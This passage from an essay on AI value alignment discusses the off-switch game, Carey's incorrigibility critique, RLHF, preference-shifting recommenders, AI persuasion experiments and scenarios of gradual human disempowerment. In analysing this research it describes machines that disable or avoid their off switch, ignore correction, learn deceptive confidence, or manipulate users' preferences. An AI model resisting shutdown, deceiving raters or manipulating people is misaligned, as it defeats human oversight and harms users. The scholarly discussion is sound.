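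In one of their examples, a woman needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she thought only of her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would infer that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In general, the total is 92 × (1 − θ) if she makes two staples and 51 if she makes one of each, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

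This makes choices harder to use as evidence, because what a person does in front of a machine depends on what she expects it to conclude. A machine that mistakes a lesson for ordinary behaviour will misread it. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of rewards, a robot learned better from demonstrations designed to teach than from those of an expert who simply collected the most reward. The robot learned best when it assumed that the human was somewhat unreliable. It learned nothing if it assumed that she acted at random, and if it assumed that she was perfect, it could not distinguish between the many values of θ that would have led her along the same path.

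The game assumes that the human knows θ and that θ never changes. The care home resident with no set trade-off between privacy and safety has no θ to reveal, and the model cannot represent values that the system itself alters.

For years researchers tried such games only in simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied the idea to a task with more than 10^400 possible goals in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The resulting assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. This is good evidence that the computation is feasible, but it is little evidence about safety, because a player can see at once that a wall is in the wrong place, and no serious harm follows if she misses it.

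### The off-switch game

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this reason can disappear if the machine is unsure whether its plan is good for people.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a woman with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she always knows which case she is in, the three options are worth

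acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

switching itself off: 0

letting her decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Letting the person decide is best because she blocks the action only when it would do harm. The robot's objective is to do what is good for her, and her decision to switch it off is evidence about what that is, so it needs no separate incentive to allow shutdown. The general theorem is that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

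Real people make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e.

Deferring is worth more than 4 only while e is below 1/3. At e = 1/2 her decisions are no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 2. A robot that is certain of the +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 × (1 − e) by deferring, so it never gains by asking a fallible person.

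A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and gave the probability that she allows an action worth U as

1/(1 + exp(−U/t)),

where a larger t means a more erratic person. At t = 10 she wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12% of the time, and deferring is worth about 5.4. At t = 20 her error rates are 38% and 27%, deferring is worth about 3.9, and the robot should act without her.

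Sometimes we would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch in a driverless car taking them to preschool. But the robot decides who counts as the toddler. It also defers less as it learns. If it becomes 99% sure of the +10, it should defer only to someone whose error rate is below about 2%. A defender can correctly reply that a robot that really is right 99% of the time should go ahead, but the robot would do the same if its confidence were mistaken.

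Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also noted that the woman's decision is the only source of information in their game about what she wants. If the robot could find out another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

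### When the machine is wrong about what it is uncertain about

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the argument fails when a programmer makes an ordinary mistake. In his example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, but one machine in ten has a plus sign in place of the minus, so it calculates the value as either 2 or 54.

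The faulty machine is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, and listens to what people tell it. But it ranks the risky action above the safe one whatever the value of θ, so no instruction changes its choice. One time in twenty, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which results in a loss of 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and since nobody can gain more than 2, people would do better not to use the machine. An off switch does not help if the machine can ignore it.

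A switch that the machine has to obey helps at first. People can ask for the safe action and press the switch if the machine starts on the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty machine that knows about the switch may find a course of action that leaves nobody able to use it. Designers could reward the machine for shutting down, but then a machine that works properly will shut down too. They could instead make the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the machine would expect from carrying on, which is called utility indifference. In Carey's simple version, such a machine leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would reduce its reward at all. It will avoid the switch if doing so increases its reward even slightly, for instance because it can use the parts for something else.

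Carey argues that people want an off switch for when everything else has failed, but that the theorem applies only if the machine's starting beliefs and its account of possible rewards contain no errors.

The replies mostly concede this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct, and had left the problem of errors in the machine's model to future work. In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a machine obey for a trial period, check whether its model predicts people's instructions, and keep obeying if it doesn't. Carey answered with the example of a machine that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same name. It predicts every instruction perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad action forever. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses the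 off-switch result and Carey's together, and suggests experiments with ways of keeping machines correctable that don't depend on uncertainty about rewards. Carey wanted a small shutdown module whose code engineers could verify, and thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the cooperative framework.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) partly does this. It offers a proof that no single reward added up over time can satisfy all five of the usual criteria for accepting correction in every situation of a certain type. These situations include ones where the agent can be shut down or can tamper with its own reward. The paper proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has met the safety requirements. In Carey's example, the imaginary 54 points could then not outweigh an order to stop.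 Someone still has to write the top-ranked requirement correctly, but that is a smaller job than describing everything people might want.

### How companies train current models

The companies behind today's language models do not usually train them to play a game of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, called the reward model, learns from paid raters' comparisons of answers to give every answer a score r such that

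probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann model of choice again, with scores in place of utilities. If A scores two points higher, a rater would choose it about 88% of the time. The language model then answers many questions, and training pushes it toward answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for writing too differently from before.

This method infers values from raters' opinions of how answers look. A rater who cannot check a medical claim may prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, and the training will then reward confidence. *AssistanceZero* lists incentives for deceptive behaviour among the method's main drawbacks. The reward model also stands in for the raters, who stand in for the public, so proxy substitution can happen at either step.

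The scores also hide disagreement among raters. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer blunt advice and 40% always prefer gentle advice. The reward model gives blunt advice a lead of about 0.4 points. It would give the same lead if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose blunt advice 60% of the time. In both cases training pushes the model toward bluntness with everyone, even though in the first case 40% of raters firmly dislike it.

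Companies also use written principles, often called a constitution. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and a model also does much of the comparing of answers that raters would otherwise do. The evidence of values then comes from the text of the principles and from what the model has learned from other writing about the meaning of words such as "harmless".

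Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think that text alone is too loose a guide for a model. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful might supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three are helpful in some sense. A constitution that members of the public helped to write included the principle that the AI should be fun, which seems hard to apply consistently. Changing the instructions also has unpredictable effects. If a company adds "but be safe" after an accident, the model may begin to refuse all medical questions.

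A published constitution has a large advantage over a million comparisons, though, because anyone can read it and object to a particular sentence. Edelman and colleagues also accept that law, though it too is largely text, works reasonably well because it has procedures for interpretation, precedents and duties attached to particular roles. This suggests that AI constitutions lack, among other things, someone with the authority to interpret them.

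### Whose values

Somebody also needs the authority to write the constitution. Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to discover the true morality and put it into machines, since people would still disagree about whether anyone had found it. He considered three ways to look for such principles: building on what most moral traditions already share, such as basic human rights; asking what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which place in society they would have; and combining people's actual views by a procedure such as voting.

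Shared principles have the best chance of wide acceptance, but they give little guidance on specific decisions. Nearly everyone in the care home would agree that the residents have a right to dignity, but the manager still could not tell from this whether to lock the front door at night. Van Lier and colleagues describe a choice between a narrow set of values, which leaves most questions to interpretation, and a broader set, which is likely to contain conflicts.

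Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent group ranking, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous in 1951. Suppose three residents have to choose between a film, music and a quiet evening. Anna ranks them in that order. Bert prefers music, then quiet, then the film. Clara prefers quiet, then the film, then music. By two votes to one, the group prefers the film to music, music to quiet, and quiet to the film, so it has no favourite. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. Second, the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Third, no single person's ranking may always prevail.

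A reward model avoids the circle because it gives everything a score, and scores always produce a consistent ranking. But it breaks the condition about pairs, since how it ranks two answers can depend on which other answers the raters saw. In the example of Anna, Bert and Clara, it would give all three evenings the same score if each pair were compared equally often.

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so one way round it is to count how strongly people feel, as Yudkowsky wanted to. If 60 people each care 1 unit about having music and 10 people each care 7 units about having quiet, quiet wins by 70 to 60. But this requires a common scale for comparing different people's feelings, and it gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. Another way is to give up on a complete ranking and let people choose separately wherever they don't have to share the result. I don't think the theorem makes combining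 values hopeless, since democracies routinely break at least one of Arrow's conditions and many govern tolerably well. But it does rule out a neutral formula that would spare designers from deciding how to combine values.

Van Lier and colleagues want designers to limit misalignment rather than try to eliminate it. They compare the task to building a playground, which can't be perfectly safe and still be fun, so its builders limit how far a child can fall and put something soft underneath. This approach seems right for a household robot, but it is less reassuring where a single failure could be enormous.

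### Why preferences may be the wrong thing to combine

All these procedures assume that people's preferences are the right input. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues objected that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and concluded that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. We judge doctors this way. A good doctor follows standards that patients, doctors and the public can dispute and revise, rather than giving patients whatever they ask for or trying to maximise humanity's satisfaction. The approach does not end disagreement, but it divides it into smaller disputes, because people who disagree about the good life may still agree about what a bookkeeping program should do.

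Edelman and colleagues add that a ranking leaves out a person's reasons for it. When a society turns against slavery, a record of preferences shows only that people's rankings changed, just as it would for a change in fashion. If one group ranks free speech above removing harmful posts and another does the opposite, the record makes this look like a difference in taste, although each side has arguments that the other could answer.

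### Full-stack alignment

Edelman and colleagues also argue that aligning AI systems one at a time is not enough. Suppose someone joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The recommendation software measures this as engagement, the company counts a daily active user, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Even if the software does exactly what the company intends, she may still spend her evenings scrolling. The researchers use *full-stack alignment* to mean simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies, markets and governments, with what people value. Intent alignment could not do this, because the institutions' own intentions are part of the problem.

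They want to achieve it with what they call thick models of value. A thick model includes some account of what a value is, but not of which values are right. For example, it might count something as a value only if a person uses it to make choices and does not treat it merely as a means to something else. Getting rich would usually fail that test, while honesty or friendship would pass. If a user told an assistant with such a model that she wanted to live healthily, the assistant might ask whether she cares about energy and enjoyment before trying to improve her blood test results.

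The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord, who co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, and others. They asked people how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in choosing the reply. Some began with answers such as telling her not to do it because of the Bible, but on reflection spoke of helping her talk to mentors with more life experience or connect the choice with her own faith. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one of these values to another in that situation would become wiser. An algorithm uses the network of these judgements to pick out the values that people judged wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

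That figure is striking for such a subject, but it measures approval of the procedure. The method does not include choosing or generating ChatGPT's replies, and Edelman and colleagues list as an open question whether values collected this way can reliably guide what an AI agent does. They also ask whether the method would work with larger and more varied populations.

I have another doubt about the interviews, which a language model conducted. A devout participant may believe that obeying scripture is the value, and that talking to mentors matters only because good mentors will tell her to obey it. If the interviewer steers her toward the milder wording about mentors, it removes the disagreement before anyone has to resolve it. Edelman and colleagues would say that she reached the new wording herself, on reflection. But they also worry that users may accept a model's suggestions, and that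 nobody could then tell those suggestions from the users' own views.

The proposals for institutions are further from being tested. One is a market intermediary, an AI system that would bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much they improved customers' lives by the customers' own standards. A fitness company, for example, would earn money when its members felt well rather than from memberships they forgot to cancel. Another is a set of AI representatives that would negotiate for citizens when private AI systems move too quickly for ordinary politics, such as when a company's system obtains permits for a project before the many people it will displace can object. It is doubtful whether people would keep real influence through such representatives, and Edelman and colleagues ask how the representatives could stay legitimate at speeds that leave no time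 for human oversight.

They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The intermediary also depends on measuring how well people's lives are going, at low cost and in a way that companies cannot manipulate. If the measure were crude, companies would aim at the measure itself, much as schools aimed at the College Board's test. The companies that now profit from engagement would also have to agree to the new contracts, or a government would have to compel them.

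## From the 2010s: systems that change what people want

Edelman and colleagues wanted companies to earn money when their customers' lives go well by the customers' own standards. But a company could also earn that money by lowering those standards. Any system that aims to satisfy people's preferences can likewise change the preferences instead of changing the world to meet them. This happened in the care home, where the residents learned to ask for less companionship.

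*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant has to overrule one of her two requests. The problem is worse if the assistant helped to change her mind. Suppose it learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health made her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly content, but the result would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

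### Russell's argument about predictable users

Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Social media companies use recommender systems, programs that choose which posts or videos each person sees, and often train them to get as many clicks as possible. Russell thought such a program could get more clicks by changing what users like than by finding things they already like. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes him: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable."

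For example, suppose a woman clicks on stories about immigration half the time she sees them, depending on her mood. If months of angry posts lead her to click nine times out of ten, the program gets 80% more clicks from her without getting any better at finding what she likes. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the program would push people toward extremes.

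A program can learn to change what people want without any concept of a mind. Ashton and Franklin (2022) quote Russell's explanation that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to get more reward. Trial and error would be enough, provided that the training credits an early post with the clicks that come months later. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) attribute the incentive to systems trained to maximize long-term reward, and want designers to estimate how a recommender would shift people's preferences before releasing it. A program trained only to get the next click has no such incentive, although it may still change people by accident.

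The step from predictable to extreme is the weakest part of the argument. Someone who watches every video about steam trains is very predictable but need not have extreme political views. Russell's reasoning explains why a program might narrow people's tastes, but whether that makes their politics more extreme is an empirical question.

### A reward function that moves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues dropped the off-switch game's assumption that what a person wants stays fixed. In their version of a Markov decision process, an action can change not only the state of the world but also θ, which here stands for everything in a person that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and moods. The probability of the next situation is

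T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where s is the present state of the world, a is the action, and s′ and θ′ are what the world and the person become. The reward is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can be worth 10 to a person today and −10 to the person she will be next year.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would now score each exposure at −100, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would score each one at +100. Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as they occur and counts doing nothing as zero. Two exposures then total −100 + 100 = 0, so the system gains nothing by showing them. With three, the total is +100, and the system's best plan is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

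The remedy this suggests, stopping systems from looking far ahead, does not always help. A misleading headline gets a click today but teaches the reader to distrust the site, and only a system with a longer horizon would take that distrust into account. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

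### Three plans for a news app

Suppose Ines likes long reports about her town, and a news app has three possible plans for the next two months. It can show her local reports throughout. It can mix in celebrity gossip during the first month, so that by the second she prefers gossip and gets nothing else. Or it can show her conspiracy videos from the start, which she hates in the first month and believes in the second. If her preferences change, they do so at the end of the first month and then stay as they are. Her satisfaction with each month depends on which preferences we use to judge it:

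| Plan | Month 1, original preferences | Month 2, original preferences | Month 1, later preferences | Month 2, later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reports | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gossip | 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Conspiracies | −5 | −5 | 10 | 10 |

If we judge both months by her original preferences, local reports get 12, gossip 6 and conspiracies −10, so the app should stick to local reports. If we judge both by the preferences she ends up with, the totals are 12, 15 and 20, and the app should show her conspiracies. If we judge each month by the preferences she has at the time, the totals are 12, 14 and 5, and the app should show her gossip.

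Judging by final preferences looks the worst of the three, because the app can shape the preferences it is judged by. Ines's misery in the first month counts for nothing once she has learned to look back on it fondly. Judging moment by moment does count the misery, but only once. If gossip were not available and the app planned four months ahead, local reports would score 24 and conspiracies −5 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 25, so it would choose the conspiracies after all.

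That seems to favour judging by her original preferences. But suppose the second plan is a Spanish course instead of gossip, with the same scores. Ines finds the first month a little dull, then comes to love reading Spanish novels, which she would originally have given a 2. Judged by her original preferences, she should not take the course, though most of us would be glad to have taken it. The moment-by-moment standard favours the course, but it also favoured the gossip. No rule based only on the scores can accept one and reject the other. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, since one can retell his story to make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics.

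Serving someone's original preferences can also make him miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and then keep him one even though he hates it.

Companies may be choosing between these standards without realising it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on engagement come closest to the moment-by-moment standard, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. A therapy chatbot trained on a model of what a patient wanted at the start would resemble the initial standard, and might encourage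 unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. These comparisons are rough, because they simplify how the training works.

The researchers compared eight standards and found that each either permitted objectionable influence or was too cautious to be useful. The most cautious standard allows a system to act only if the result would be at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that standard. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help their friends and children acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

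The table leaves out what Ines wants to become. She may wish she were someone who read Spanish and dread becoming someone who reads gossip, and that difference would distinguish the two plans. Such wishes are close to Frankfurt's second-order volitions, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model should be able to represent them. Including them would not settle everything, because a system that can change what Ines wants can probably also change what she wants to want.

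### What experiments on feeds have found

Whether recommender systems do this to people is a separate question. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some consenting users' usual Facebook or Instagram feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and level of polarization did not detectably change. Related studies on Meta's platforms removed reshared posts, reduced content from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements, and also found no effect on such attitudes.

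Later researchers changed the content of the feed more directly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which looked for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence. After three days without changes, the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed for some users and added more such posts for others. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, while those who saw more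 felt 2.48 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also moved in the expected directions while people were scrolling, but the survey afterwards showed no detectable effect on emotions.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months around the same election. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Another replaced political posts with ones in which someone broke with their side, such as a conservative taking a typically liberal position. Taken together, the five narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly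 worse experiences. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similar amounts. The browser extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds.

These two experiments show that a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents, but the effects are small and come from feed changes that researchers designed to produce them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X's own algorithm instead. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed.

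Switching the algorithm on changed several opinions among people who had been using the chronological feed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists, and those who had just switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. People who switch it off continue to see posts from the accounts it led them to follow.

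People who had already chosen the chronological feed may also be unusual in ways the researchers could not measure, such as wanting more control. That could explain part of the difference, so the evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than the evidence for the effect of switching on.

### What a null result can exclude

The Meta experiments are good evidence that switching to a chronological feed does not quickly cure polarization. They also count against the view that the ranking alone keeps millions of people angry from week to week. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right, the ranking's effects can last after it is removed, so the experiments cannot show that it never had an effect.

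Slow changes are also hard to detect. Stray and colleagues estimate that American partisan hostility has risen by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. If feeds caused all of it, three months without them would make a difference of about 0.15 degrees. A study accurate to within 2 degrees, roughly the margin in the ten-day experiment on X, would need to run for more than three years to detect the effect. Larger studies can detect smaller effects, but few people will take part in an experiment for years, and the platform may change its algorithm in the meantime.

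An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people leaves everyone else's unchanged. If politicians and journalists write angrier posts because the algorithm promotes them, participants in both groups will read those posts and live in a society shaped by them, so comparing the groups cannot reveal that effect. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a platform adopts them than they did in the experiment, partly because people who write posts would adapt. This is plausible, but someone who believes that feeds do enormous harm can use the same reasoning to explain away any null result, so it should not count as evidence of harm by itself.

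None of these experiments tested Russell's claim that algorithms make people more predictable. A direct test would randomly assign people to use a feed for different lengths of time, then measure how accurately a fixed program could predict their clicks. The results from X are compatible with his claim, but also with a simpler explanation, that the algorithm promoted posts that got many reactions and some readers found those posts convincing.

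### Conversations with a persuasive machine

A chatbot, unlike a feed, can answer a particular person's objections, but an early experiment showed that it may not have to argue to change someone's views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant's slant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The suggestions may have convinced them, or they may have come to agree with the text because they thought of it as their own.

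Researchers then turned to systems that argue openly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the AI to focus on giving information, a strategy that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of large experiments that Hackenburg also led.

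The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

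The debaters then had eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it wrote 294 words a message, almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their minds.

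In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of this had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, whereas most people outside the study can close the chat. The comparison is therefore better evidence of who is more persuasive in a written argument than of how much AI will change public opinion.

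The lasting effect of many such conversations is unknown. If each one left a shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, one conversation a week would move a person almost 99 points in a year. Nobody's opinion of a tax is that easy to move, so the effects must level off at some point, but we cannot learn where from an experiment with a single conversation.

### Opinions and values

A person can change her opinion without changing her values. A woman who cares about fairness may support a new tax, then oppose it when she learns that it falls mainly on the poor, because she still cares about fairness. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were full of factual claims, so many of the changes in opinion were probably of this kind. People who gave more to Save the Children very likely cared about children before anyone talked to them.

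Similarly, the 2023 feed experiment on X shifted opinions about Trump and Ukraine but not party loyalty. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* that deeper political identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted. That may be true, but finding no change in party loyalty is not evidence for it. Party loyalty is also not quite a value, since someone whose values stay the same may leave a party that has changed. Warmth toward the other party is not quite a value either, although years of contempt for half the country could well affect how much someone values tolerance.

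To show that a machine had changed someone's values, researchers would have to find a shift in how that person weighs, say, liberty against safety, on questions the person had never discussed with the machine. The shift would have to last, even after the researchers corrected any false beliefs the person had picked up. Asking people to state their values might not be enough, since in value capture they can keep using the same words after their values have changed. None of these experiments showed a lasting shift of this kind, so they give good evidence that AI systems can change opinions but only indirect evidence about value change. The indirect evidence still matters, because people often revise what they care about after their beliefs about the world have changed.

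### Persuasion and manipulation

Changing someone's values, as teachers and novelists do, is not wrong in itself. Much depends on the method. Persuasion by reasons offers a person considerations that bear on the question and leaves her able to examine and reject them. Manipulation changes her mind by means that do not depend on whether the considerations are good, such as deceiving her, frightening her or wearing her down.

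By this standard, the finding about factual claims is troubling. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with how far people's views moved, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. If an argument works equally well when its premises are false, it does not seem to work by giving people good reasons. The same could be said of most conversations, because nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and we do not accuse a friend of manipulation if she sincerely passes on a mistake. That defence is less convincing for a system that someone has instructed to win whatever the merits of the case.

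Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations of why more claims persuade more people, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a listener. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the claims are true, the first two are ordinary persuasion, and the AI is better informed than a debater. The third is closer to manipulation, because a long list of bad arguments would work too. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by giving some people many weak claims and others a few strong ones. They could also let people read at their own pace, since instant replies may leave less time to think of objections.

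Another common test is whether the influence would last if the person knew about it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that telling people an AI wrote a message has not been found to make it less persuasive. But this reveals only the source of the message, not the method used to persuade them. The slanted writing assistant might well fail a test that revealed both, because someone who learned that it had been set up to favour one side would have good reason to reconsider what she wrote with it.

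Feeds are harder to classify because a ranking offers no argument. In the ten-day experiment on X, 74% of participants did not notice any effect on what they saw, and this was equally true of the ranking meant to reduce hostility and the one that increased it. If shaping people's feelings without their noticing is manipulation, then the ranking meant to reduce hostility was manipulative too, although these participants had consented to an experiment. Platforms may be unable to avoid influencing people, since every feed has some order and even a chronological one favours whoever posts most often, but they can tell people what a ranking is likely to do and let them choose. That choice would mean more if people could also reverse its effects. On X in 2023, people who switched the algorithm off still followed the accounts it had led them to follow.

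## From 2019: how people could lose influence although no system disobeys

People who can see and undo software's effects on their opinions still need a way to act on the opinions they end up with. Since 2019 several AI researchers have argued that people could lose this ability even if no AI system manipulates them or refuses an order. The care home's residents lost their say even though the scheduling software followed every instruction. These researchers think something similar could happen to whole economies and states, because each organisation has good reasons to hand decisions to AI.

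### Companies that stop needing people

In the essay "What failure looks like" (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow failure alongside the more familiar one in which machines seize power. He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure, but not what they can't. For example, a police force can cut reported crime by preventing crimes or by making them harder to report, and software trained to lower the figure will use whichever works. People would notice some of these failures and fix the measures, but Christiano thought this would become harder as the systems grew more complicated. He also thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

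This is proxy substitution on a large scale, but people also lose influence. Christiano imagined investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to do some good with the money, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they are succeeding. The investors would still choose where the money goes, but their choices would have little effect on what happens.

In 2021 Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a scenario he called a production web. In it, companies automate their management because software decides faster, and those that keep human executives fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, so that one makes steel for the robots that build another's factories. Their boards no longer understand the business, but profits are rising and nobody wants to be the first to stop. The companies eventually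 use up land, water and air that people need to live.

Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to the same result whichever agents carry it out. If one board refuses to automate, a competitor takes its customers, so it makes little difference what any one board wants or how any one machine works. But a law that binds every company at once could still change the result, so it matters whether governments would be able and willing to pass one.

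Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave an evolutionary version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems seem to meet these conditions, since developers make many different systems, build new ones from old ones, and copy the ones that do best. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

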